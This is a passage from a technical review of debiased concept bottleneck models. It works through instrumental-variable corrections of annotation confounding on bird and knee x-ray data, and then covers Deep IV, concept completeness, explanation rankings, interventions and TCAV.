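Now suppose that $u$ is 1 in 90% of class 1 and in 10% of class 0. It is still 1 in half of all examples, but it now goes with the label, like water behind ducks. The average of class 0 is $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.12$, and that of class 1 is $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.88$. After subtracting the mean, they are −0.38 and +0.38. The first stage now overstates the difference between the classes, at 0.76 instead of 0.6. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of each class with $u = 1$, the difference it finds is

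$$0.6 + 0.2\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

| Share with $u=1$ in class 0 | Share with $u=1$ in class 1 | Class averages | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 and 0.80 | −0.30 and +0.30 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.12 and 0.88 | −0.38 and +0.38 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.28 and 0.72 | −0.22 and +0.22 |

More data does not reduce the error of 0.08 in the second row. It only reduces the error from chance, which is about 0.02 in each class average with 25 examples per class and an independent confounder. The 0.08 error also cannot be detected from the averages, because a concept with a true difference of 0.76 and no confounding could produce the same 0.12 and 0.88.

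The first stage can even create a difference between two classes that have the same true value. If that value were 0.1, the averages in the second scenario would be 0.12 and 0.28. So if water makes annotators see a blue sheen on a bird, the averages will overstate how blue ducks are.

Context associated with the label can also affect the image without affecting the annotations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a review that restates Bahadori and Heckerman's equations, notes that the image may then hold more information about the label than the debiased concepts do. In that case, even perfectly debiased concepts would lack some of the information needed to predict the label.

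### Instruments against measurement error

The annotation $c$ is an imperfect measurement of $d$, and instruments have long been used to correct such errors. Bahadori and Heckerman cite a 2006 textbook on measurement error by Carroll and colleagues. Angrist and Pischke trace the idea to papers by Wald in 1940 and Durbin in 1954. This use developed separately from the use of instruments against confounding, which began with Philip and Sewall Wright's work on agricultural markets in the 1920s. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, still treats the two as different literatures.

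In the classical case, the error is independent of the true value and does not affect anything else. The textbook chapter *Endogeneity and Instrumental Variable Estimation* gives the example of years of schooling as an imperfect measure of education. Some of the variation in recorded schooling is error, which has no effect on earnings, so a regression underestimates the effect of education (attenuation bias).

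The two-class example can show both attenuation and confounding. Suppose the concept is "green back" and the greenness of the image equals $d$, so the true slope is 1. The variance of $d$ is 0.09 and that of the error $0.2u$ is 0.01. If $u$ affects only the annotation, attenuation reduces the slope from a regression of greenness on $c$ to $0.09/(0.09+0.01) = 0.9$. If $u$ is green light that also affects the image, so that greenness is $d + 0.4u$, the slope is 1.1, and confounding makes the concept seem to matter more than it does. Replacing $c$ with the class averages gives a slope of 1 in both cases, as long as $u$ is independent of $y$.

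Another possible instrument is a second measurement of the same thing, which *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes as a special kind of instrument. For CUB, a second worker would judge the attributes in each photograph. This would help against accidental slips, which two workers rarely share, and would preserve the differences between individual birds. But both workers would see the same green reflection and might well make the same mistake. The species can also help against this kind of error, because it does not depend on the light in the photograph.

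### Real differences within a class

Averaging removes $\varepsilon_d$ along with the confounder, so the first stage recovers $f_1(y)$, the value typical of the class, rather than the individual's own value $d$.

Suppose that class 1 in the example is a species with equal numbers of males and females, and that the true value is 0.9 for males and 0.5 for females. The average true value is still 0.7, and the average annotation is still 0.8. The first stage assigns 0.8 to every bird. Subtracting the constant of 0.1 gives 0.7, which is 0.2 too low for every male and 0.2 too high for every female. With the same correction, the original annotations are off by only 0.1. For this species, the "debiased" values describe individual birds less accurately than the annotations did.

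More generally, once the constants are removed, the mean squared error of the annotations is the variance of $h(u)$, and that of the class averages is the variance of $\varepsilon_d$. Averaging therefore brings the values closer to the truth only if the circumstances of the photographs distort the annotations by more than the members of a class actually differ from one another. This is plausible for "green back" in cormorants, but much less so for the colour of a species whose males and females look different.

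Epidemiologists face the same trade-off when they replace an unreliable measurement, such as a person's reported diet, with an estimate of the true value. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains that the estimate contains Berkson error. In its simplest form, this means the true values scatter around the estimate, as individual birds scatter around their species average. This scatter does not bias the slope of a linear regression, so it does little harm to a study of how diet affects disease on average. It matters more for a CBM, because the user wants to know about the bird in one photograph.

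### When the label is a valid instrument

Dean and colleagues write that a suitable instrument is seldom available. A CBM's training data always includes a label, which makes Bahadori and Heckerman's method easy to apply, but not every label meets the three conditions.

Relevance is the easiest condition to check, since the class averages show whether a concept differs between labels. When the concept barely differs, as with "pink back" in most birds, much of the variation between the averages may be due to chance. Angrist and Pischke warn that estimates from such weak instruments are unlikely to be informative.

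Exclusion fails in Bahadori and Heckerman's graph because the label has a direct arrow to the image. In the two-class example, suppose the birds of class 1 also have green legs, which no concept describes, and that these add 0.3 to the greenness of the image. The average greenness of the two classes then differs by 0.9, while the concept averages differ by 0.6. The standard two-stage estimate would be 1.5 instead of 1 because it attributes the effect of the green legs to the concept "green back". This failure does not affect the first stage, whose derivation uses only the equation for the annotations. It becomes a problem when a network learns to predict the class averages from images, because green legs then predict them as well as a green back does.

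The first stage depends on the label being independent of the confounder, which Cho considers the most important condition. Researchers can dispute whether it holds even in well-known studies. Angrist and Pischke mention the objection that families whose children are born in different seasons may differ in background, so quarter of birth may not be independent of the other causes of wages.

In CUB, the score of 0.5 for hidden body parts can violate this condition. If a share $p$ of a species' pictures hide the belly, and the workers are certain about the others, the average "green belly" score is $(1-p)\,d + 0.5p$. When $p$ is 30% for every species, the averages run from 0.15 to 0.85 instead of from 0 to 1, but their order is correct. If $p$ is instead 60% for a swimming bird and 10% for a perching bird, and neither has any green on its belly, their averages are 0.30 and 0.05. The first stage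 then makes the swimming bird look greener only because its belly is more often under water.

The knee x-rays are a harder case. Koh and colleagues note that radiologists use the clinical signs directly when they assess the grade. If a radiologist mistakes a shadow for a bone spur, the mistake can raise both the "bone spur" score and the grade. Shadows would then be more common among knees with high grades, as in the second scenario of the example, and averaging by grade would preserve part of the error. Having different radiologists read the signs and the grade would prevent one radiologist's mistake from affecting both, but they could all still misread the same shadow.

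Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for patients who had never reached grade 2, which adds an error that necessarily depends on the label. Suppose small bone spurs really average 0.3 among knees in the lowest grade, and 60% of those knees belong to such patients. The recorded average is then 0.12. The higher grades have no such zeros because their patients got the full assessment, so the class averages exaggerate the difference between mild and severe arthritis.

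Bahadori and Heckerman did not test their method on the x-rays. For medical images, a label from a separate source, such as a laboratory test, would be a safer instrument than a grade someone assigned by reading the same image. Even then, the confounder could be correlated with the label, for example if a hospital examined its sickest patients on a different machine.

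## Second and third stages: from input to debiased concepts to label

The first stage uses labels to debias the concepts of the training photographs, but a new photograph has no label. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore train a concept predictor in the second stage to estimate the class averages from the image, and a label predictor in the third. The finished model is again a CBM and takes only a photograph as input.

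### Predicting the class averages from the image

The second stage trains the network to predict the average annotation for a photograph's label, $\hat d(y_i) = E[c \mid y_i]$, instead of the photograph's own annotation $c_i$. If the network predicts a green back from greenish reflections, its prediction for the misjudged cormorant will be close to the annotation of 1.0 but far from the average of 0.12.

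The second-stage network estimates a probability distribution $p(d \mid x)$ over concept values rather than a single value per concept. Bahadori and Heckerman chose this because they found that concept predictions from images can be highly uncertain, and they wanted the label predictor to account for this uncertainty.

For the birds, they use ResNet152 with one output logit for each of the 312 concepts, and treat each logit as the mean of a Gaussian distribution. They estimate each concept's variance from the logits of the original annotation scores. Since scores of 0 and 1 have infinite logits, they first move all scores into the range from 0.05 to 0.95, which keeps the logits between about −2.9 and 2.9. The most uncertain concepts include black napes, foreheads and throats, and the least uncertain include several wing shapes.

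### Averaging the label predictor over possible concept values

The third stage fits the label predictor $f$ so that its average output matches the label:

$$\int f(d)\, dp(d \mid x_i) \approx y_i.$$

The left side is the mean of $f(d)$ over the concept values the picture might have, weighted by their probabilities. It generally differs from $f$ applied to the mean concept value. Suppose $f$ predicts "crow" with certainty whenever the "black back" score is above 0.5, and never otherwise. If a picture's score is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, its mean is 0.6, and applying $f$ to that mean gives "crow" with certainty. Averaging the outputs gives the correct probability of 50%.

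Averaging can also make interventions more sensible. In sequential training, $f$ learns to predict the label from predicted concept scores. If the concept predictor is uncertain and its scores all fall between 0.3 and 0.7, $f$ learns to treat 0.7 as strong evidence and is never trained on the value of 1 that a user might enter by hand. With averaging, $f$ instead has to give the right label probabilities for the concept values themselves, including values far from the mean.

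Bahadori and Heckerman took this step from Deep IV, a version of two-stage least squares for neural networks. In *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), Hartford, Lewis and colleagues explain it with the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. The confounder is a big conference, which raises both prices and demand, and the instrument is the cost of fuel.

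Let $z$ be the fuel cost, $a$ the price and $r$ the sales. The first Deep IV network learns the distribution $F(a \mid z)$ of prices at a given fuel cost. The second network, $h$, predicts sales from price, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( r_i - \int h(a)\, dF(a \mid z_i) \Big)^2.$$

If $h$ is linear, with $h(a) = \gamma a$, the integral is $\gamma E[a \mid z_i]$. The second stage then needs only the mean price given $z_i$, so two-stage least squares can replace each price with its prediction. If $h$ is nonlinear, the second stage needs the whole distribution of prices given $z_i$.

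| | Deep IV | Debiased CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first network | Fuel cost | Photograph |
| Uncertain quantity | Ticket price | Debiased concepts |
| Function inside the average | Sales at a given price | Label predictor |
| Value to match | Actual sales | Label |

The photograph takes the place of the fuel cost, but it is not an instrument, because the light affects it. The averaging therefore has a different purpose in each method. In Deep IV, it helps to remove the confounding, since conferences are equally common at all fuel costs. In the debiased CBM, the first stage is meant to remove the confounding, and the averaging only accounts for uncertainty about the concepts.

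### Sampling the concepts

The integral over 312 uncertain concepts has no simple formula, so Bahadori and Heckerman approximate it with the Monte Carlo method. In each training step, they draw 25 sets of concept values from $p(d \mid x)$, pass each through the label predictor and average the outputs. The label predictor has three layers with 312, 312 and 200 units, and an extra connection that carries the concept values directly to the second-to-last layer.

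The number of draws matters because random variation in the average adds to the loss. With squared loss and $B$ draws, the expected loss for one picture is

$$\Big(y - E[f(d) \mid x]\Big)^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f(d) \mid x)}{B}.$$

The second term penalises a label predictor whose output depends strongly on the uncertain concepts, even if its average is correct. In the crow example, the variance is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.25 with one draw and 0.01 with 25. Hartford and colleagues remove the penalty entirely. The gradient of the squared loss is a product of two averages, and they estimate each from a separate, independent set of draws. One draw for each average is then enough, and they recommend using the remaining computing time for more training examples.

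Averaging also hides detail in $f$. A label predictor that switches rapidly between 0 and 1 as a concept score changes slightly has an average of about 0.5 over a broad distribution, the same as one that always gives 0.5. The two are barely distinguishable from the training data, but their outputs are very different when a user sets the concept to an exact value. Dean and colleagues call this kind of problem ill-posed.

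*Regularized DeepIV with Model Selection* (2024) deals with this by adding a penalty on the size of the fitted function, so that training approaches the smallest function that fits. It gives the first rigorous guarantees for a Deep IV-type method and stresses the importance of the penalty, which the original Deep IV lacks. Without a restriction like this, a debiased CBM could predict the labels of new photographs well and still respond erratically to interventions.

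Held-out data can't fully establish whether the networks are right. Hartford and colleagues use it to choose among versions of each network, but they point out that a lower loss doesn't show how far $h$ is from the true function. The concept predictor in a debiased CBM has the same limitation, since its loss measures the distance to the class averages because nobody has recorded the true concepts $d$.

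### The linear case

With a linear label predictor, $f(d) = w \cdot d$, the average is

$$\int w \cdot d \; dp(d \mid x) = w \cdot E[d \mid x],$$

so sampling is unnecessary. If the concepts also have a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance, fitting that distribution is the same as minimising the squared error of its mean. The algorithm then consists of three ordinary regressions:

1. Predict the annotations $c_i$ from the labels $y_i$, which gives the class averages $\hat d(y_i)$.
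2. Predict the class averages $\hat d(y_i)$ from the images $x_i$.
3. Predict the labels $y_i$ from the output of step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are the sequential training that Koh and colleagues described, with class averages in place of annotations. Bahadori and Heckerman call this independent training in an early draft, but in independent training the label predictor would learn from the class averages. That would prepare it poorly for uncertain pictures. There are only 200 different lists of class averages, one per species, so the label predictor would never be trained on the intermediate values that the concept predictor produces when it cannot distinguish two species.

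### What the second stage converges to

The second-stage targets depend only on the label, which determines what an ideal concept predictor would learn. Consider a picture $x$ for which the probability of each label is $P(y \mid x)$. If the network outputs the value $m$ for concept $j$, its expected squared error is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\big(m - E[c_j \mid y]\big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best output:

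$$m_j^*(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, E[c_j \mid y].$$

The ideal debiased score is thus an average of the class averages, weighted by how probable each class is for the picture. A network with enough capacity and unlimited training data would converge to it.

In the two-class example with an independent confounder, the class averages are 0.2 and 0.8. If a picture has a 90% probability of belonging to class 1, its ideal debiased score is

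$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

The confounder $u$, say green light, does not appear in this calculation. An ordinary CBM learns to predict the annotation $c = 0.1 + 0.6y + 0.2u$. If the picture clearly shows whether the light is green, the ideal ordinary score is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ in normal light and 0.84 in green light. The debiased score is 0.74 in both cases. The expected true value is 0.64, so the debiased score is still too high by the constant 0.1 that the first stage cannot detect.

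The exact ideal score depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, a common loss for probabilities, has the same minimum as squared error on the scores. Squared error on the logits averages the logits of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.75. In every case, the ideal score depends on the image only through the class probabilities.

This has a surprising consequence: an ideal second stage adds no information to an ordinary species classifier. Anyone with the classifier's probabilities and a table of class averages could compute all 312 debiased scores by multiplication, without training a concept predictor. An older technique, indirect attribute prediction, works in exactly this way. According to *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a review of methods for recognising classes that have no training pictures, it estimates the probability of attribute $a_m$ as

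$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_k p(a_m \mid y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x).$$

Indirect attribute prediction first predicts the probabilities of the known classes and then looks up their attributes, whereas direct attribute prediction trains a separate classifier for each attribute. Bahadori and Heckerman train their network to predict concepts, as in the direct method, but because the targets are class averages, its output tends towards that of the indirect method.

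Two pictures with the same class probabilities therefore get the same ideal scores, even if the birds look different. A red male and a brown female of the same species get the same "red breast" score if the network is certain of the species. A cormorant whose back is out of view gets the same "green back" score of 0.12 as one whose back is visibly black.

Intermediate scores are also ambiguous. Suppose a dark picture could equally well show a Pelagic Cormorant or a Green Violetear, and that the hummingbird averages 0.9 on "green back". The debiased score is then 0.51, which reflects the network's uncertainty between the two species. A reader might instead think that the back is partly green, or that the network cannot detect its color clearly.

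Lighting can still affect the scores the formula produces. If poor light reduces the probability of class 1 from 90% to 60%, the score in the two-class example falls from 0.74 to 0.56. The first stage prevents the network from learning the annotators' lighting-related mistakes, but the network can still misidentify the species.

The formula also determines the ideal distribution $p(d \mid x)$, which consists of 200 points, one for each species' list of averages, weighted by the class probabilities. The bird model instead uses Gaussian distributions that vary independently for each concept. If a picture could show either an all-black or an all-green bird, some draws will combine a black back with a green tail, which neither species has. A mixture of several Gaussians, which Hartford and colleagues use for continuous quantities, could represent the two alternatives much better.

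Real concept predictors only approximate the ideal. With only about 25 training photographs per species, a network may learn what black wings look like across many species more easily than it learns to recognise each species separately. The predictions in Bahadori and Heckerman's examples are at least close to the class averages. For the misjudged cormorant, the debiased network predicted 0.11 for "green back" and 0.16 for "green upper tail", compared with averages of 0.12 and 0.07. For an Ivory Gull whose back the annotator could not judge, it predicted 0.08 for "green back", compared with an average of 0.06. A network could produce such values either by recognising the species or by correctly detecting no green on the bird.

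The same holds for targets from a majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can reach 100% concept accuracy on these targets by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table. The debiased version replaces the zeros and ones in this table with averages.

### The reversed regression

After the first stage, textbook two-stage regression would use the class averages to predict the image, to estimate how strongly a concept affects the image. Bahadori and Heckerman justify reversing this step by arguing that a statistical link is equally strong in both directions.

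Swapping the two variables changes a regression slope, though it leaves their correlation the same. Take the two-class example in which the greenness of the image is $d + 0.4u$, where $d$ is the true value of "green back" and $u$ is green light. The variance is 0.09 for the class averages and 0.13 for greenness, and their covariance is 0.09. The correlation is 0.83 in both directions. The textbook regression of greenness on the class averages has a slope of $0.09/0.09 = 1$, which is the true effect. The reversed regression has a slope of $0.09/0.13 \approx 0.69$.

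When the slope is estimated in the textbook direction, green light is noise in the outcome and averages out with enough pictures. In the reversed direction, it is noise in the predictor, so it reduces the slope however many pictures there are. Green light also still affects the predictions, adding 0.4 to the greenness of a picture and hence about 0.28 to the debiased score. A concept predictor trained on the original annotations has a slope of 0.85, so green light adds 0.34 to its score. If the network can measure only greenness, debiasing makes only a modest difference.

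It helps much more if the picture also reveals the light, for instance through a green tint in the background. The best linear predictions from greenness and light together are

$$\text{debiased score} = \text{greenness} - 0.4u + 0.1, \qquad \text{ordinary score} = \text{greenness} - 0.2u.$$

The debiased network subtracts the entire effect of the light, while the ordinary network subtracts only half, because the light partly misled the annotators and that network learns to reproduce their mistakes.

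The reversed regression therefore keeps one guarantee of the instrumental-variable approach. As long as the confounder is independent of the label, it adds only a constant to the targets, so reproducing errors caused by the circumstances of a photograph does not help the network match them. Unlike the instrumental-variable approach, however, the reversed regression does not estimate how a concept affects the image. It also does not ensure that a concept score depends on the part of the image that shows the concept, since the network can still rely on green legs or on the water behind a duck.

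*Mostly Harmless Machine Learning* (2020) explains that, in the textbook direction, replacing a variable with predictions from a non-linear first stage can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Economists call this a "forbidden regression". The remedy is to keep the original variable and use the predictions as its instrument. With a linear first stage, the two procedures give identical estimates.

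For birds, the first stage is linear, because taking class averages is equivalent to linear regression on 200 yes-or-no variables, one per species. For continuous labels, Bahadori and Heckerman use a neural network, so a textbook second stage would need the remedy. Their own second stage uses the predictions as targets rather than as predictors, so neither the economists' warning nor their guarantee applies directly.

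### Concept completeness and the residual network

Even perfectly clean concepts may be incomplete. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for how complete a set of concepts is. They developed it for explaining a network that somebody has already trained:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

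A score of 1 means the concepts predict the label as well as the full network does, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guessing. Yeh and colleagues find the best accuracy from concepts by training a small network to convert the concept scores back into the full network's internal activations, which the rest of the full network uses to make the prediction. They note that a version of the score can measure how well concepts explain a dataset rather than a particular network.

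Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts, so a set that lacks a single concept can explain nothing about the label. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 if an odd number of features are present and 0 otherwise, where each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the label, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last feature raises it to 1.

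Bahadori and Heckerman's method does not require complete concepts, but they propose an optional way to measure what is missing. After the third stage, they compute the residual for each picture, which is the part of the label that the CBM failed to predict:

$$r_i = y_i - \int f(d)\, dp(d \mid x_i).$$

A network $q(x)$ that can use any feature of the image then learns to predict the residuals. If the CBM gives the correct species a probability of 0.7, the residual for that species is 0.3. The more accuracy improves when $q$'s output is added to the CBM's prediction, the less complete the concepts are.

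The order of training matters because concepts and other features often carry the same information. Bahadori and Heckerman fit the CBM first, which attributes as much as possible to the concepts and leaves only the remainder to $q$. If they trained $q$ first, it could predict the species on its own and leave little for the concepts to explain. Even with the CBM fitted first, any part of the final prediction that came from $q$ would lack a concept-level explanation.

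With class averages as targets, this procedure can greatly overstate completeness. In the two-class example, the ideal score for the single concept "green back" is $0.2 + 0.6\,P(y{=}1 \mid x)$, so the label predictor can convert a score of 0.74 back into a probability of 90%. The residual network then has nothing to add, and the concept appears complete even if the network recognised the class entirely by its legs. The same can happen with 200 species, because 312 averages per species are generally enough to recover all the class probabilities. The residuals therefore measure the label information missing from the concept scores, which may be much less than the information missing from the concepts themselves.

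Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much information the concepts contain about the species by predicting the species from the image-level annotations alone. Their best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy. Koh and colleagues' standard image network reached 82.5%, and guessing would give 0.5%, so these figures give a completeness score of about 0.45. Koh and colleagues' joint model reached 80.1% accuracy from its predicted concepts, for a score of 0.97.

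Errors in the annotations account for some of this difference, and an image network may also detect gradations that yes-or-no annotations cannot record. Saralajew and colleagues therefore don't treat 37.5% as a strict upper limit, but they consider CUB's set of concepts incomplete. Predicted concepts can still have a completeness score near 1, because the predicted scores can carry information about the species that the annotated attributes do not.

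## Computing a concept-level explanation

To explain a prediction for a photograph, Bahadori and Heckerman rank the concepts. A concept ranks high if its debiased value for that photograph is well above its average over the whole dataset.

### The debiased score

For photograph $x_i$ and concept $j$, the score is

$$s_j(x_i) = E[d_j \mid x_i] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} E[d_j \mid x_l].$$

The first term is the value that the second-stage network predicts for this photograph. The second is its mean prediction over all $n$ photographs.

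Subtracting the mean removes the constant that label-independent bias adds to every species' average. It also stops common concepts from dominating the list. If "black eye" averages 0.85 over all birds and 0.90 for crows, its raw value would put it near the top of the list for every crow, but subtracting the mean leaves a score of only 0.05.

With an ideal concept predictor, the score becomes

$$s_j(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\big(E[c_j \mid y] - E[c_j]\big).$$

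When the network is certain of the species, the score is the species' average minus the overall average, so every photograph of that species gets the same ranking.

In the Pelagic Cormorant photograph, the annotator gave "green back" a 1.0, but the average for the species is 0.12 and the debiased network predicts 0.11. These numbers measure certainty, so 0.12 lies between "definitely absent" (0) and "probably absent" (0.17) and does not mean that 12% of the pictures show a green back. Suppose "green back" averages 0.10 over all birds. Its debiased score is then 0.01, too low for the concept to stand out. With a model that reproduced the annotation, the score would be 0.90, and the explanation would probably include "green back" among the main reasons for the prediction.

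However, the annotator may have been right. eBird's *Pelagic Cormorant* page describes the bird as "Blackish overall with glossy green head and body", and the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife notes that its back shines green in bright light. Bahadori and Heckerman consider a green back unlikely because the species average is low, but the average would also be low if the gloss rarely showed in photographs. In that case, 0.11 would be reasonable for a typical photograph of the species but wrong for this one.

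Bahadori and Heckerman also print the 15 highest-ranked concepts for six pictures, from both the debiased model and an ordinary CBM. These are the first eight for one of them:

| Rank | Debiased CBM | Ordinary CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red primary colour | Grey underparts |
| 2 | Red crown | Grey breast |
| 3 | Red forehead | Grey belly |
| 4 | Red throat | Multi-coloured belly pattern |
| 5 | Red nape | Multi-coloured breast pattern |
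| 6 | Red breast | Grey nape |
| 7 | Red underparts | Bill shorter than head |
| 8 | Red belly | Red breast |

The ordinary model's 15 concepts include both grey and red for the breast, belly, throat and underparts. The debiased list is more consistent, though most of its remaining entries are "rufous" versions of the same body parts, probably because some workers called the same colour red and others rufous. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a list copied from a table of species averages would also be consistent. Bahadori and Heckerman test the ranking more formally by removing the lowest-ranked concepts and retraining the label predictor.

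### What the ranking leaves out

The formula for the score does not contain the label predictor $f$. The score measures how unusual a concept value is, and a value can be unusual without affecting the label. "Red crown" would still rank second in the table above if $f$ ignored it.

For the same reason, the ranking does not depend on which species the user wants to know about, although a red crown may be evidence for one species and against another. It also puts missing attributes at the bottom. A missing red shoulder patch may be what rules out a Red-winged Blackbird, but "red shoulder" would get a score near or below zero. Researchers have other measures for how concepts affect a prediction:

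| Measure | What it shows about "green back" |
|---|---|
| Debiased score | How far the predicted value is above the average for all birds |
| Weight times activation | How much the concept adds to one species' total |
| Intervention | How the prediction changes when a user replaces the value |
| Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) | How often a small step towards "green back" inside an ordinary network favours a species |
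| Causal concept effect | How much the output changes if the back in the picture turns green and everything else stays the same |

### Weight times activation

A linear label predictor computes a total for each class $k$:

$$t_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,\hat c_j.$$

Concept $j$ contributes $W_{kj}\hat c_j$, and the contributions plus the constant $b_k$ add up exactly to the total. The invented cormorant from the beginning had logits of 3 for "black back", −2 for "green back" and 1 for the bill length. With weights of 1.0, −0.3 and 0.8, the contributions are 3.0, 0.6 and 0.8. The missing green back counts in favour of the cormorant because a negative weight multiplies a negative logit.

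To see why the model chose the cormorant over the Green Violetear, we have to compare each concept's contributions to the two classes. For the Green Violetear they are −3.0, −3.0 and −0.2, so the black back accounts for 6.0 of the 10.6-point gap and the missing green for 3.6. Comparing classes is safer than reading one class alone, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class changes that concept's contribution to each class but leaves all predicted probabilities the same.

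Contributions also depend on where zero lies. On a scale from 0 to 1, an absent concept contributes nothing, however informative its absence is. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a CBM that standardises each concept before the linear layer, using its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the training set. The contribution is then

$$W_{kj}\,\frac{\hat c_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

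which combines how unusual the value is with how much weight the model gives it. Multiplying the debiased score by a weight would do much the same. But the label predictor that Bahadori and Heckerman trained on birds has three layers, so a concept has no single weight, and its effect can depend on the other concepts.

### When a short list gives a different label

Even exact contributions can mislead a user who sees only the largest ones. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM to recognise 200 human actions, using concepts from GPT-3, activations from CLIP and a sparse linear label predictor. For one picture, the model correctly predicted "frying", and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven".

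In total, 332 concepts had non-zero contributions. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest for each class, the model predicted "cooking", with "frying" second. The other 307 contributions added up to about as much as the top eight. If those eight averaged 1.0, the 307 would average 0.026, too little for any of them to appear in a readable explanation.

This is a single picture, and "frying" and "cooking" are close enough that a small change can swap them. But this kind of model generally depends on many concepts. When Tong and colleagues made the label predictor sparse enough to use an average of 31 concepts per class, accuracy fell to about 12%, compared with 41.5% for their main CBM. They suspect that the many small contributions carry leaked information, including about gender, the bias they were trying to reduce.

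Short explanations work better when a model uses few concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a typical prediction depends on only about ten. Keeping only the three largest contributions gave 79.16% accuracy, against 54.91% for three concepts chosen at random from those with positive contributions. The debiased CBM's lists, which show 15 of 312 concepts, could be checked in the same way by recomputing the label from the listed concepts alone and seeing whether it changes.

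### Interventions

An intervention works with any label predictor, linear or not. Replacing the predicted value of concept $j$ with a value $v$ changes the total for class $k$ by

$$\Delta_k = t_k(\hat c \text{ with } \hat c_j = v) - t_k(\hat c).$$

For a linear predictor, this equals $W_{kj}(v - \hat c_j)$. In the cormorant example with reflections, the "green back" logit was 3. Changing it back to −2 raises the cormorant's total by 1.5 and lowers the hummingbird's by 7.5.

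Koh and colleagues used interventions both to explain predictions and to correct them. A radiologist could learn, for instance, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had found a normal joint space. To simulate corrections on the knee x-rays, they replaced predicted concepts with the annotated values, in an order they had chosen on separate validation data. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were replaced, the independently trained model did best, since its label predictor had learned from annotated concepts. A linear label predictor benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

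These effects concern the model's prediction, not what would happen if a treatment changed the concept in the patient.

Correct values can also make a prediction worse. Suppose a model adds two concepts whose true values are both 1, so the right answer is 2. If it predicts 1.5 and 0.5, the errors cancel. Correcting only the first gives 1.5, and the answer is right again only after the second correction. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

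$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the expected label loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ the loss before them. They mainly study models that pass extra, unlabelled information to the label predictor alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless: the model keeps all the information about the label, and each concept's information stays in its own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. Penalising any rise in loss as concepts are corrected one by one, together with training on fully corrected concepts, greatly reduced the harm.

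*TRACE* (2026), a CBM for tracking brain tumours in 3D scans, addresses a related cause, which is that the label predictor has adapted to systematic errors in the predicted concepts. During training, it replaces randomly chosen concept predictions with their true values and penalises any resulting change in the output. This step improved performance more than any other component.

Debiased concepts create a further difficulty for interventions, because the label predictor learns from estimates of class averages. A user who sees a red male of the imagined species that averages 0.4 for "red breast" would naturally enter 1. This value is correct for the bird but far from the 0.4 that the model associates with its species, so the correction could make the model predict another species. Bahadori and Heckerman did not test interventions.

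### TCAV and its debiased variant

TCAV explains an existing network that has no concept bottleneck. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by asking whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then runs both sets through the network up to some layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

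Let $a(x)$ be the activations for picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the logit in the direction of the vector:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which this slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

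If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive slope, the score is 0.9, whether the slopes are steep or almost flat. Any set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They reject concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

The vector may not isolate the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept. It may also fail to separate correlated concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an experiment on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The vectors for beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction, so a network that relies on beards could appear to rely on neckties.

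Bahadori and Heckerman suggest debiasing TCAV by using the class averages in place of the annotations, but report no experiment. For "green back", the misjudged cormorant would move from the positive examples to the negative ones, along with every other picture of its species. Greenish light would no longer be more common among the positive examples if it is equally common for all species.

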